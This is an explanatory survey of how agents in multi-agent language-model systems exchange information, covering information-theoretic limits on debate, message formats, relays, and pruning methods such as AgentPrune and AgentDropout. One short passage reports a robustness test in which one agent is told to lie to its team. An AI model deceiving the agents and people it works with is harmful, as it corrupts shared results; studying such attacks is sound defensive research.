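The number of tokens a message uses depends on how long it is and how many agents read it. The message is useful if it helps those agents answer better. If a coordinator reads twenty pages of reports and gives the answer it would have given without them, the tokens were wasted. Cutting links between agents or shortening messages is harmless only when it removes content that would not have improved the recipients' answers.

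Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, provides a measure of a message's value called mutual information, which is the amount by which reading the message reduces uncertainty about an answer. The unit is the bit, the information gained from learning the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. If reading the message does not change the odds, the mutual information is zero, however long the message.

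### Agents that hold the same evidence

In most debates, every agent receives the same question and has no material of its own. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that no exchange can then add information about the answer. Call the answer Y, the evidence that everyone has X_shared, the evidence that only individual agents have X₁ to X_K, and the full transcript of the conversation H. The result is

$$I(Y; X_1,\dots,X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; I(Y; H \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0.$$

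In words, if the private evidence adds nothing about the answer to what everyone already knows, neither does the conversation.

An agent writes the first message from its evidence and the random choices a model makes when it picks words. Each later agent also uses the messages before its own, so the whole transcript depends only on the agents' evidence and on randomness unrelated to the answer. By the data processing inequality, nothing produced this way can contain more information about the answer than the evidence itself. Given all the evidence, the best possible guess is therefore no better with the transcript than without it.

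*The Reasoning Trap*, a 2026 paper on closed debates, applies the same theorem round by round. The amount of information about the evidence cannot increase from one round to the next unless an agent retrieves something new, and it can decrease when a vote or summary replaces the full answers. This loss depends on each round using only the previous round's outputs, whereas agents in an ordinary debate still have the question in their prompts and can go back to it.

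The condition in the theorem applies to all the private evidence taken together. Suppose three agents each hold a random 0 or 1, and the question is whether the sum is odd. An agent that learns one other agent's number still has only a 50% chance of being right, but an agent that learns both knows the answer. A developer who tested each link on its own would find each one useless and might remove them all.

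When the evidence is split among agents, messages can help a great deal, but they cannot make the team better than an ideal single agent that has all the evidence. Tran and Kiela (2026) prove this limit in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. An agent with the full context could write the team's messages itself and then decide from those messages alone, as the team does, so its lowest achievable error rate is no higher than the team's.

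### What talk can do without new information

These theorems describe a reasoner that draws every conclusion its evidence allows, which language models do not do. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure for limited reasoners, called usable information, as the improvement in prediction that evidence gives the best predictor in a restricted class, such as predictors that must finish within a certain time. An encrypted letter and its plain text contain the same information in the ordinary sense, because unlimited computation could turn one into the other, but only the plain text is usable to a reader who cannot break the code. Decryption therefore creates usable information, although by the data processing inequality no processing can create information in the ordinary sense.

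A message can also pass on the results of computation. An agent that has used 5,000 tokens to find the right substitution for an integral can send it in one line, and another agent can build on it. But a single agent could have used those 5,000 tokens itself. The no-gain theorem therefore doesn't settle whether a debate does better than independent answers that use the same number of tokens, as Sajjadi Mohammadabadi points out, and only experiments can settle it.

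Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, divide a planner's error rate into the lowest rate that its information allows and an excess that comes from using the information badly. Further discussion of the same reports can reduce only the excess. In their experiment, a planner that assigned service appointments from specialists' short reports got five of eight right. A reviewer that saw the same reports also got five right, while one that could open the specialists' records got all eight right after reading 2.25 extra records on average. The planner's decisions were already the best that the reports allowed, so the first reviewer had nothing to improve. The experiment had only eight cases, but the researchers could calculate the limit exactly.

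Gains from teamwork on ordinary benchmarks are harder to interpret. *Learning Who Talks to Whom* (2026) reports that teams beat single-agent prompting by more than sampling noise on HotpotQA and contest mathematics, but not on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The paper attributes the gains to complementary evidence and differing solution paths. But if every agent reads the same mathematics problem, their messages add no new information in the strict sense, so any gain must come from extra computation. Independent attempts might have gained as much, and a comparison with single-agent prompting doesn't test that.

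Talk without new information can also make answers worse. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi models a debate in which, each round, a fixed share of the wrong agents change to the right answer and a fixed share of the right agents change to a wrong one. If those shares are 30% and 10%, and 60 of 100 agents start out right, 12 improve and 6 get worse. If 90 start out right, 3 improve and 9 get worse. The break-even point is 30/(30 + 10), or 75%, and a team that starts above it loses accuracy by talking. Real agents probably respond to how many others disagree with them, which the model leaves out. An external check, such as running code against tests, raises the break-even point because it stops agents from switching to wrong answers.

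### Sufficiency: sending probabilities or facts

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, name three requirements for useful communication between agents that hold different evidence. Sufficiency means that the message format preserves all the information the joint decision needs. Selection means that the sender identifies the relevant evidence and sends it. Utilization means that the recipient draws the right conclusion from what arrives. To separate the three requirements, they built artificial tasks for which they could calculate the correct probability of every answer. They ran these tasks mainly on two open models, the 9-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5. In most tests, agents chose which facts to send and a program copied them, so agents could not distort them.

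In a simple example, two agents must decide whether a delivered connector matches the order. One knows which type the customer ordered, and the other knows which type arrived. Each type is equally likely to be A or B, independently of the other. Whichever type an agent sees, it calculates a 50% chance of a match. If the agents send each other only this probability, both reports are accurate, but neither agent learns what the other saw, and the team still has a 50% chance of being right. If they send the types instead, they can tell whether the delivery matches.

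Chu and Shen score forecasts by logarithmic loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A 50% forecast scores 0.693, and a certain, correct forecast scores 0. Their measure of sufficiency is the lowest average loss possible from exact local probabilities minus the lowest possible from all the evidence. For the connectors, the difference is the full 0.693.

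In other tasks, agents need to send only their probabilities. Suppose three agents are judging whether a machine is faulty. All know the result of an inspection that is right 75% of the time, and each has a private sensor that is right 70% of the time. The inspection indicates a fault, which makes the odds 3 to 1. Two sensors also indicate a fault and one does not, so the first two agents arrive at odds of 7 to 1 and the third at 9 to 7. Multiplying the three gives 63 to 1, which is much too high because it counts the inspection three times. Dividing twice by the inspection's odds of 3 to 1 gives 7 to 1, or 87.5%, the same result a single agent with all the readings would reach. The method works when the private readings are independent of each other once the machine's true state and the inspection result are known.

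With this correction, both Qwen models recovered the exact joint probability in all 32 patterns of readings. But the probability reports took 33.6 tokens and four model calls, compared with 24 tokens and one call for the three raw readings.

A longer version of the connector task added capacity and temperature requirements. Combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications gave 60. Both Qwen models had calculated their local probabilities exactly, so the 16 errors came from the message format. In another test with nine settings, the larger model's penalty for using probabilities was within 0.020 of the calculated loss in all nine. The smaller model made errors of its own and matched the calculation less closely.

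Reports of equal length and accuracy can also differ in value. In an example that follows from a theorem by Ao and colleagues, two service providers must share one of 100 time slots, numbered 00 to 99, and each specialist knows its own provider's only free slot. If both specialists report the first digit and the digits match, ten slots remain possible and the coordinator may need ten checks. If one reports the first digit and the other the last, only one slot can fit both reports, and two checks are enough. Reporting the same digit can still take fewer checks on average when the providers rarely share a free slot, because two different first digits immediately show that they don't. A developer who judges each agent's summary separately would rate the two schemes equally.

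### Selection: when it pays to ask first

In another of Chu and Shen's tasks, one agent has a manual with K entries, each recording whether an error code calls for service, and the other knows which code has come up. If only the manual holder may write, its message has to cover every code, because it doesn't know which one has come up. With 64 entries, there are 2⁶⁴ possible manuals, so if the message has fewer than 64 bits, at least two manuals must produce the same message. Those manuals differ in some entry, and a question about that entry will get a wrong answer for one of them. Tolerating occasional errors reduces the number of bits needed, but that number still grows in proportion to K.

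If the other agent sends the code first, log₂K bits (rounded up) are enough for the question and one bit is enough for the reply, where K is the number of entries. The total is 7 bits for 64 entries and 11 bits for 1,024.

The researchers tested manuals of 16 and 64 entries with a limit of 64 delivered tokens. Asking first gave 100 correct answers out of 100 with both Qwen models. Sending as many entries as would fit gave 74 correct answers. Only seven entries fitted, and they included the right one in 29 cases, so at least 45 of those answers were guesses. When both agents knew the code from the start, both methods got all 100 right, and the manual holder needed only 10 tokens.

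Letting the models choose which entries to send without knowing the code was worse than filling the message mechanically. The larger model sent 4.9 entries on average and answered 69 questions correctly, while the smaller one sent 2.8 and answered 66. Because the models couldn't tell which entry mattered, a shorter message was less likely to contain it.

The advantage of asking first also depended on the encoding. In the original format, each one-bit entry took about seven tokens. When a program packed the table into hexadecimal digits, each covering four entries, a complete 64-entry table and the code together took 28 to 33 tokens. The one-way message then produced the right answer in all 50 sampled cases, as asking first did. Packed tables of 256 and 1,024 entries did not fit within 64 tokens, and asking first was ahead again, with 25 of 25 correct at both sizes, against 22 and 18 for the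 one-way message.

Asking first also takes more computation, with three model calls instead of one. With the larger model, it delivered fewer than half as many tokens to the recipients as the one-way message did, but it used 12,203 tokens per case in total, compared with 4,680. A method that minimises message traffic can therefore cost more to run.

### Utilization: complete messages that the reader gets wrong

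With a limit of 256 tokens, the whole packed table of 1,024 entries reached the reader. The reader still got 22 of 25 questions right when it had up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, and all 25 with the same prompts and up to 32,768 tokens. Three errors are few, but in those cases the reader needed more computation. Asking first also got all 25 right, but used about eight times the computation of the one-way message with the smaller reasoning allowance.

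Readers were also poor at recognising that something was missing. The smaller Qwen model sometimes sent an empty message instead of the code. All 18 of its errors in the two turn-taking methods occurred in these exchanges, and in 17 of them the reader gave its guess a probability of 0 or 1. Gemma, a small model from Google, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, so asking first produced 35 correct answers, compared with 37 for the one-way message. Gemma always answered correctly in the 16 exchanges where both the code and the right entry arrived.

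These are small models exchanging structured facts in artificial tasks, so the rates will not carry over to stronger models writing freely, but the failures also appear in ordinary language. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave five copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a choice between four candidates. All five saw criteria that favoured a wrong candidate, and each also saw some of the private criteria that favoured the right one. A single agent with all the criteria chose correctly 92.5% of the time. The five agents in debate chose correctly 18.2% of the time, below the 25% expected from random choice. All five agents mentioned all of their private criteria in only 6% of cases. Chu and Shen cite a similar benchmark, HiddenBench, on which groups built from 15 different models scored 30.1%, compared with 80.7% for one agent with all the facts. Human groups also tend to spend their discussions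 on what everyone already knows.

### How the need for messages grows

In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) calculated how many messages a team needs when each agent holds an equal part of a long input. They used a simplified mathematical model of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models.

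| Task | Messages needed | Time saved by splitting the input |
|---|---|---|
| Look up one entry when every agent knows the question | A fixed number | None |
| Track a state through a sequence of changes | Grows with the number of agents | Substantial |
| Follow a chain of k linked facts | Grows with k | None |

When the input is split among agents and the task is to look up one entry, the agent that has the entry reports it and the others can stay silent. To track a state, such as the position on a chessboard after a long list of moves, each agent works out the combined effect of its own stretch of moves and passes on the result, so the agents can work at the same time. A question such as "who is the friend of B's boss?" doesn't allow this, because no agent can look for the friend until another has named the boss. Each further relationship in the question requires another exchange of messages.

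The researchers also prove that a team cannot save time on a growing task while keeping the number of messages fixed. A fixed number is enough only when a single agent could do the job in a fixed number of steps. Adding agents reduces the total number of steps by at most a constant factor, although that count leaves out the repeated reading of a long history, which dividing a job can reduce. In their tests, the performance and token use of real language models closely followed the predictions.

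### Relayed messages as a bottleneck

In many teams, one agent finishes its part of a job and passes a summary to the next. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) analyses these relays with the information bottleneck, a theory of how to shorten a signal while keeping what it reveals about something else. The paper first considers summaries of unlimited length. Each agent could then pass on its entire context, and a chain of agents could reproduce a single agent's work exactly. If the job is divided the same way, any difference between the chain and the single agent must therefore come from what the summaries leave out.

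Leaving things out has a benefit and a cost. If M is the first agent's context and m the summary, the gain from using a team at that step is

$$G = H(M \mid m) - \beta\,\Delta(m).$$

The first term is the amount of context that the summary removes. Δ(m) is the removed information that the next agent needed, and β is the weight on that loss. Yu and colleagues assume that β rises with the model's ability. A long context distracts a weak model, so removing most of it helps. A strong model can find what it needs in the full context, so it gains little from the summary and omissions hurt it more. The team helps when the context removed exceeds β times the relevant information lost.

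Tran and Kiela's proof that one agent can always match a team assumes that the agent uses its whole context well. If the agent misses relevant facts in a long or noisy context, a team that filters the material can do better, though it cannot outperform an ideal reader of the full context.

Yu and colleagues compared a chain of agents with a single agent that followed the same plan but kept everything in its context. The table gives the chain's advantage over the single agent in percentage points. In ALFWorld, agents do household tasks in a text-based world. In WideSearch, they collect facts into a table, and in WebShop, they buy a product that meets a description. TravelPlanner checks itineraries for common sense at each stage and for hard constraints on the whole trip, such as the budget.

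| Benchmark | Relay needed | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Short | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| WideSearch | Short | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| TravelPlanner, common sense | Short | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| WebShop | Longer | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| TravelPlanner, hard constraints | Longer | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |
| WorkBench | Very detailed | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |

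The pattern fits the theory. When a short summary was enough, every model gained, though the strongest gained little. On the hard travel constraints, the strongest model lost 23 points. The losses of 0.5 and 1.4 points on WorkBench mean almost nothing, since they amount to about one and three tasks out of 210.

The formula itself is harder to test. The relevant information lost is always part of the context removed, so Δ(m) can never exceed the first term, and the predicted gain is negative only if β is greater than one. Yu and colleagues did not measure β, and they classified the benchmarks by judging what each task required, so the formula explains the results more than it predicts them.

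The choice of baseline also makes the team look better than it is. On ALFWorld, an ordinary single agent without the team's plan solved 90.3% of tasks with the strongest model, slightly more than the team's 89.5%. With the weakest model, the team solved 54.5% and the single agent 36.6%. When the researchers removed the object's location and state from the relay, details the next agent was supposed to need, the weakest model's team still solved 53.0%. Those details therefore contributed little to its advantage, most of which came from working in a shorter context.

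A summary that is sufficient for the next agent may omit something a later agent needs. Suppose an agent books a flight and passes the arrival time and city to the agent that books the hotel. The hotel agent needs nothing else, but the agent that later checks the budget needs the fare. Yu and colleagues show that a summary sufficient for the next step remains sufficient later only if that step's result captures everything from the earlier context that later steps depend on. Global constraints such as a budget often violate this condition.

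Nobody can calculate exactly how much relevant information a summary of a real document loses. He, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design*, estimate how much a summary retains by comparing the probability a model assigns to it given its source document with the probability given other documents. Models generally did better when the summaries they read retained more information per token. The estimate cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of documents compared, which is about 4.3 bits for twenty patient records. A summary could reach that limit by including details that identify the patient while omitting the test result the question is about.

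He and colleagues also found that 36.3% of the faulty summaries contained a wrong answer, 33.3% contained no answer, and 30.4% left out details that the reading model needed.

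## Cutting agents and links before the work starts

A developer who runs the same team on thousands of similar questions can look once for agents and links the team doesn't need, delete them, and use the smaller team from then on. This is called pruning, after a technique for shrinking neural networks by deleting the connections that matter least. Other methods choose a new team for every question, which takes extra computation each time. Pruning takes more computation at the start, because finding out whether a team needs a particular agent or link usually means running the team many times.

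### How AgentPrune chooses links

Zhang and colleagues released *Cut the Crap* in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Its method, AgentPrune, deletes links within and between rounds but keeps every agent.

Zhang and colleagues call a team's communication redundant if the same agents could do at least as well with only some of their links. If G is the full graph, G_sub a graph with fewer links and φ the team's score on a task, the condition is φ(G_sub) ≥ φ(G). Because φ is measured on a particular task, a link can be redundant for arithmetic but necessary for programming. The scores are estimates from a limited number of questions. If two teams are equally good, the smaller one will score higher about half the time, so a single favourable comparison does not establish redundancy.

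In the experiment that motivated AgentPrune, Zhang and colleagues had four GPT-3.5 agents answer MMLU questions, first with every possible link within a round and then with every possible link between rounds. Deleting 10% to 30% of the links at random raised accuracy by up to 2.83 points. Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that AgentPrune's MMLU test has 153 questions. If the random-removal experiment used the same set, the largest gain is about four questions, which is less than the score's standard error of three to four points. The experiment is good evidence that a densely linked team can lose some links without obvious harm, but weak evidence that losing them improves accuracy.

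Li and colleagues ran a similar test on teams from G-Designer, a method that draws a graph for each question. They removed between 5% and 80% of the links, making ten random selections at each level. Most of the selections lowered accuracy on both MMLU and HumanEval, so it matters which links are removed, at least in teams like these. G-Designer had already selected the links in its graphs, so they probably had fewer to spare than a complete graph.

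AgentPrune learns which links to keep. It gives each link a weight and draws M versions of the team, including each link with a probability equal to its weight. If the links within a round form a loop, it deletes a random link from the loop. Each version then works on a question and receives a score.

The score comes from running a program against tests or comparing an answer with the correct one, so calculus cannot show how it would change if a weight changed slightly. AgentPrune estimates this with a policy gradient, a standard tool of reinforcement learning:

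$$\nabla_S\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(G)] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=1}^{M}\phi(G_k)\,\nabla_S\log p_S(G_k).$$

Here S is the table of weights, φ(G_k) is the score of the k-th version and p_S(G_k) is the probability of drawing that version. The update raises the weights of links that appeared in successful versions. A version that fails scores zero and leaves the weights unchanged. On an easy benchmark, where most versions succeed, nearly every link that AgentPrune draws gains weight, so chance strongly influences how the links rank.

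The researchers also subtract a penalty for the rank of the table of weights, which is the number of independent patterns in its rows. Suppose each row is a sender and each column a recipient. If four agents all write to a fifth, their rows are identical and the rank is one. If five agents form a chain, the four senders have four different recipients and the rank is four. The penalty therefore favours teams whose members write to the same few recipients. Minimising rank is computationally intractable, so AgentPrune uses the nuclear norm, the sum of the table's singular values, which is 2 for this star and 4 for the chain. Without the penalty, the version of AgentPrune that starts from a complete graph lost at most 1.1 points on any of six benchmarks.

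Finally, AgentPrune ranks the links by weight, deletes the lowest-weighted fraction p and keeps the graph fixed from then on. Zhang and colleagues call this one-shot pruning because it doesn't repeat a cycle of cutting and retraining. They recommend it for teams of more than three agents whose structure is more complex than a chain.

For short questions, AgentPrune trained its weights on only five or ten examples. A team of five has 20 possible links within a round and another 20 between different agents in successive rounds, so AgentPrune was setting about 40 weights from very few right and wrong answers. With more training questions, accuracy rose and varied less, but token use rose too.

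Some of the resulting teams still make sense. On MMLU, the critic kept many incoming links and the knowledge expert many outgoing ones. In one graph, the psychologist had no outgoing links. On GSM8K, a team had two maths solvers. After pruning, one made an early attempt, while the other read everyone's work and answered last.

### What AgentPrune saved

Zhang and colleagues tested AgentPrune with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old. The table gives their results for teams of five GPT-4 agents in two existing systems. AutoGen is a general framework for conversations among agents, and GPTSwarm trains its own graph of links. The percentages are calculated from the token counts.

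| System | Benchmark | Input tokens before | Input tokens after | Change in input | Change in output | Accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | MMLU | 0.49M | 0.35M | −28% | −3% | +0.65 |
| AutoGen | HumanEval | 0.49M | 0.32M | −36% | +7% | +1.24 |
| AutoGen | GSM8K | 4.33M | 3.79M | −12% | +16% | +2.79 |
| GPTSwarm | MMLU | 3.06M | 0.99M | −68% | −23% | −0.93 |
| GPTSwarm | HumanEval | 2.74M | 0.75M | −73% | −26% | +0.47 |
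| GPTSwarm | GSM8K | 14.01M | 3.53M | −75% | −77% | +0.84 |

Two of the paper's percentages disagree with its token counts. For GPTSwarm on GSM8K, the paper reports a 61% reduction, but the counts give 75%, which matches the reported bill. For AutoGen on GSM8K, it reports 40%, but the counts give 12%, and the reported bill matches neither. At $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, the prices that reproduce the other rows, the counts give a bill of $72.62 after pruning, barely below the $73.21 before it, while the paper reports $59.60. The same combination with three agents cut input tokens by 36%, so the input count of 3.79 million may be a misprint.

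The AutoGen rows show the limits of cutting links. The agents read less, but all five still ran and wrote answers, and on two of the three benchmarks they wrote more than before. Because output is expensive, cutting input by 28% and 36% lowered the bill by only 19% and 17%.

GPTSwarm's output fell by as much as 77%. Removing links is unlikely to explain a drop that large, because every agent still has to answer. Zhang and colleagues attribute GPTSwarm's high token use partly to the repeated optimisation of its graph. The large savings in the lower half of the table therefore probably include tokens that another method spent on its search, and a developer with an ordinary fixed team should expect savings closer to those in the upper half.

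Pruning may also protect a team from a lying agent. When the researchers told one randomly chosen agent to lie, a fully connected team scored 78.4% on MMLU, down from 83.1%. With AgentPrune, the attacked team scored 83.9%.

### When the training pays for itself

AgentPrune uses extra tokens in training before it saves any, because each round runs M versions of the team. Zhang and colleagues give the token use of its two stages, which determines whether it saves tokens overall.

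Suppose a team works on one long task for K rounds and uses the first K' of them for training. Let L be the number of tokens that the full team spends on link messages in one round, and q the number it spends on giving every agent the question. Without pruning, the task costs K(L + q). The training stage costs MK'(L + q). In the remaining rounds a fraction p of the links is gone, so that stage costs (K − K')((1 − p)L + q). Subtracting both stages from the original cost gives

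$$\text{saving} = \big[\,pK-(M+p-1)K'\,\big]L-(M-1)K'q.$$

The first term is the saving on link messages, and it is positive only if

$$pK > (M+p-1)K'.$$

The second term is never positive, because each extra version of the team has to read the question again.

The savings formula printed in the paper multiplies L by (1 + p)K − (M + p)K', which is too large by K − K'. If AgentPrune draws one version per training round and cuts no links, it does exactly what the original team does and should save nothing. The formula derived from the two stages gives zero in this case, but the printed one gives a saving of (K − K')L.

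With M = 10 versions, one training round and half the links cut, the left side of the condition is 0.5K and the right side is 9.5, so the team needs more than 19 rounds to save any link traffic. Over eight rounds, the unpruned team would use 8L on links. The pruned team would use 10L on training and 3.5L on the remaining seven rounds, a loss of 5.5L, whereas the printed formula would give a saving of 1.5L. Most question-answering teams stop after two rounds, so training the weights separately for each question would use more tokens than it saved.

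AgentPrune therefore has another mode for benchmarks with many short questions. It trains on the first Q' questions, makes the cut, and uses the same smaller team for the rest. The condition has the same form, with questions in place of rounds:

$$pQ > (M+p-1)Q',$$

where Q is the total number of questions. The paper's own formula for this case is correct. With ten training questions and the same M and p, the team saves link traffic only after 190 questions. On 153 MMLU questions it would lose, and on GSM8K's 1,319 test questions it would save about 43% of link traffic instead of the nominal 50%. With five training questions, the threshold falls to 95.

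Training one team and reusing it assumes that the team suits all the questions. Some evidence comes from *Do We Always Need Query-Level Workflows?* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which compared searching for one workflow per benchmark with writing a new workflow for every question. The best fixed workflow came within 1.5 points of the tailored ones on all four benchmarks and was slightly ahead on HumanEval. The search ran every candidate on a whole validation set, which took between about one million and a hundred million tokens, and scores stopped improving long before the search ended. The best candidates scored so similarly that a full validation run could hardly distinguish them.

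### Removing agents round by round

*AgentDropout* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extends AgentPrune by also removing agents. For example, if a psychologist agent's answers reach no other agent, the team can save more by not running it. The method can also remove different agents in different rounds, on the theory that a role may help to start a discussion but not to finish it.

AgentDropout trains the weights twice. It first sets every weight to 0.5 and trains the links within each round for accuracy alone. It then removes from each round the agent whose incoming and outgoing links have the lowest total weight. Next it resets the weights, because removing an agent changes which agents depend on which. Finally, it trains all the remaining links with the rank penalty and deletes the weakest. When the researchers trained only once and made both cuts together, a team of Llama 3 agents averaged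 66.47% instead of 68.70%.

In one example, a team with five roles was asked which particle's light the Rydberg equation, a formula for hydrogen, cannot predict. AgentDropout left out the historian in the first round and the knowledge expert in the second. The mathematician gave the answer, the hydride ion, in the first round, pointing out that the equation assumes a single electron and the ion has two. The team therefore had the solution after one round, whether or not those agents were left out.

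The researchers tested models of three sizes on the same six benchmarks as AgentPrune. The token figures are averages per benchmark.

| Model | Team | Accuracy | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Full | 65.72% | 4.7M | 1.0M |
| | AgentPrune | 66.51% | 4.2M | 1.0M |
| | AgentDropout | 68.70% | 3.3M | 0.84M |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Full | 90.76% | 4.9M | 1.0M |
| | AgentPrune | 90.81% | 4.1M | 0.98M |
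| | AgentDropout | 91.58% | 3.1M | 0.77M |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Full | 92.69% | 4.5M | 0.95M |
| | AgentPrune | 93.25% | 3.7M | 0.95M |
| | AgentDropout | 93.72% | 3.0M | 0.78M |

Compared with the full team, AgentPrune used 11 to 18% fewer input tokens and almost the same number of output tokens. AgentDropout used 30 to 37% fewer input tokens and 16 to 23% fewer output tokens. Wang and colleagues report smaller reductions in their abstract, 21.6% for input and 18.4% for output, because they compare AgentDropout with AgentPrune there.

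The accuracy gains are harder to interpret. On Llama 3, removing only agents gave 66.83% and removing only links gave 66.06%, but removing both gave 68.70%, almost three points above the full team. Wang and colleagues also tested choosing either the agents or the links at random. Random agents with learned links averaged 66.69%, and learned agents with random links averaged 66.13%. Both scores are below the complete method, so learning what to cut seems to help, but they are also above the full team, so even partly random cuts did not lower accuracy on these benchmarks.

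The main results used a removal rate of 20% for agents and links. At 80%, which leaves one of five agents in each round, the Llama 3 team used 1.1 million tokens instead of 5.7 million and still scored 66.01%, slightly more than the full team, so most of the full team's work made no measurable difference on these questions. A single Llama 3 model reasoning step by step scored 65.61% with 0.18 million tokens, so it is unclear what any of these teams adds at an equal token budget.

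AgentDropout took 40 training questions from each benchmark and sampled 10 or 20 versions of the team at a time. The two training passes take about 80 runs of the team if the questions are divided among the versions, or 800 if each of ten versions answers every question. On MMLU, the pruned Llama 3 team used 28% fewer tokens per question, so the savings would offset the tokens used in training after roughly 300 questions in the first case and 2,900 in the second.

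The same pruned graph can serve related tasks, which spreads the training over more problems. The researchers trained the graph on one of four sets of arithmetic and algebra problems and used it on all four. Depending on the training set, the average score across the four ranged from 72.46% to 73.24%, compared with 73.40% when each set had its own graph. All four sets are short mathematics questions, so the test doesn't show whether a graph trained on mathematics would work for code.

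*AgentSlimming* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent in a team an importance score, then removes redundant agents or replaces them with low-cost ones. After each change, the system compares the team's performance with a baseline and rejects the change if the loss is too great. If the baseline is the original team, small losses cannot build up. If each change were compared only with the previous version, ten changes that each lowered the score by half a point could all pass and leave the team five points worse. The check also guards against weak replacements, which lowered the scores of centralised teams in the test by Kim and colleagues. Chen and colleagues report savings of up to 78.9% in average token cost with negligible loss of performance. That is the best case, and it may reflect cheaper tokens as well as fewer of them.

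### Why the share of links does not predict the saving

In August 2026, Li and colleagues published a study that varied the cuts to agents and links separately. Unlike in the methods above, a small neural network chooses which agents and links to remove for each question, though the developer fixes the share of each to remove.

To train this network, the researchers measured what each link contributes by running the team five times with the link and five times without it, for 40 questions per benchmark. They gave a link credit if removing it lowered the average score, and a smaller amount if removing it made the final answers vary more from run to run. They then ranked the links and trained the network to predict which parts of a team would remain after a given cut. The idea comes from Granger causality, a statistical concept in which one thing counts as a cause of another if knowing about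 the first improves predictions of the second.

Testing links by removal avoids the problem in the earlier example of three agents that each hold a 0 or 1, because removing either message from the full team would show that it mattered. But if two links carry the same fact, removing either one does no harm because the other still delivers it, so both get a low score, and a large enough cut may delete both. Li and colleagues did not test combinations of links because their number grows too quickly.

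The table shows the results for G-Designer's teams of Qwen3-8B agents, averaged over six benchmarks. Without any cuts, the teams scored 89.63% and used 19.0 million tokens.

| Links cut | Agents cut | Tokens saved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 1.7% | 90.05% |
| 50% | 0% | 2.2% | 89.77% |
| 75% | 0% | 5.3% | 90.13% |
| 25% | 20% | 25.1% | 90.71% |
| 50% | 20% | 23.3% | 89.01% |
| 25% | 40% | 42.6% | 88.71% |

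Removing three-quarters of the links saved 5.3% of the tokens. If the saving were proportional to the links removed, all the links would account for only about 7% of the tokens. The rest goes to instructions, questions, the agents' own answers, and a final agent that reads every answer regardless of how the other agents are linked. When prompts are this long compared with messages, even a perfect choice of links could not save much.

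Removing an agent eliminates its whole call, the messages it would have sent, and the answer that the final agent would have read. The nominal share also understates the cut because the method rounds up to whole agents. At 20%, a team of five loses one agent, but so does a team of four, which is a quarter of the team. At 40%, a team of four loses two agents, or half the team. Most of the tokens in the experiment came from SVAMP, a set of arithmetic problems solved by teams of four.

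Another problem with counting links is that G-Designer's graph may include links in both directions between two agents, but only one of them can carry a message within a round. In four examples that the researchers examined, the graph had six links within a round and the team used three. After the cut, two were left and the team used one. Agents may also write longer or shorter answers when their input changes, and other agents then have to read those answers. This is one way that cutting 50% of the links could save less than cutting 25%, even with 20% of the agents cut in both cases.

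The best setting raised average accuracy by 1.1 points, but the gains on the smaller benchmarks were only a few questions. The 1.09-point gain on MMLU is fewer than two questions out of 153, and the 2.29-point gain on HumanEval is about three problems out of 124. Removing two of the five agents caused a more serious loss on HumanEval, where accuracy fell by 6.52 points, or eight problems, while no other benchmark lost more than one point. Li and colleagues suggest that agents with different roles contribute different things to a program, such as writing it and checking it, whereas several agents solving an arithmetic problem mostly repeat each other.

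Two examples support this. In one, a painter has 12 rooms to paint at seven hours each and has finished five. All four agents in the original team calculated 49 hours, so removing one of them saved 28.5% of the tokens without changing the answer. In the other, the team had to say who uses a "paddy wagon". The knowledge expert in the original team had linked the phrase with the police. Without this agent, the mathematician took the wagon to be for carrying unmilled rice, the historian read that and agreed, and the final agent chose "rice farmer", even though two agents had answered correctly on their own.

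In a third example, the pruned team probably did better by luck. The question was how many apps someone had deleted from a phone. The original team answered 47 because one agent used the number of files by mistake and two others copied the error. The pruned team correctly answered 3. The agent that made the mistake in the first run had read only the question in both runs, so pruning could not have been why it avoided the mistake in the second. Li and colleagues caution that the runs were independent samples, so the examples do not prove what caused each change.

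Their method also cut another 24.9% of the tokens in teams that AgentPrune had already reduced, and raised average accuracy from 89.51% to 90.09%. Most of this saving came from removing an agent from each team, which cutting links alone does not do. The method also cut tokens by 8 to 25% in teams with a chain structure, although a chain has hardly any spare links.

These totals leave out training. With six links per graph, as in the examples, testing each link with ten runs takes 60 runs per question and 2,400 for the 40 questions. On MMLU, where the method saved 31.5%, a developer would need to run the team on about 7,600 questions to make up for those training runs, fifty times as many as the test contains. The trained network worked on teams from methods it had not seen in training, so developers could reuse it across methods, but each benchmark had its own network.

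Pruning can also increase token use. In *SHARP*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) pruned the software around single agents, such as tools, instructions and memory handling. They switched off one component at a time, measured the change in success and tokens, and then removed the least valuable components. In two of their five test settings, some pruned versions used more tokens than the original. Gao and colleagues explain that an agent may keep making calls after the job is done if it loses a component that helps it recognise that it has finished. A team could have the same problem if it lost the member that checks the work and ends the discussion.

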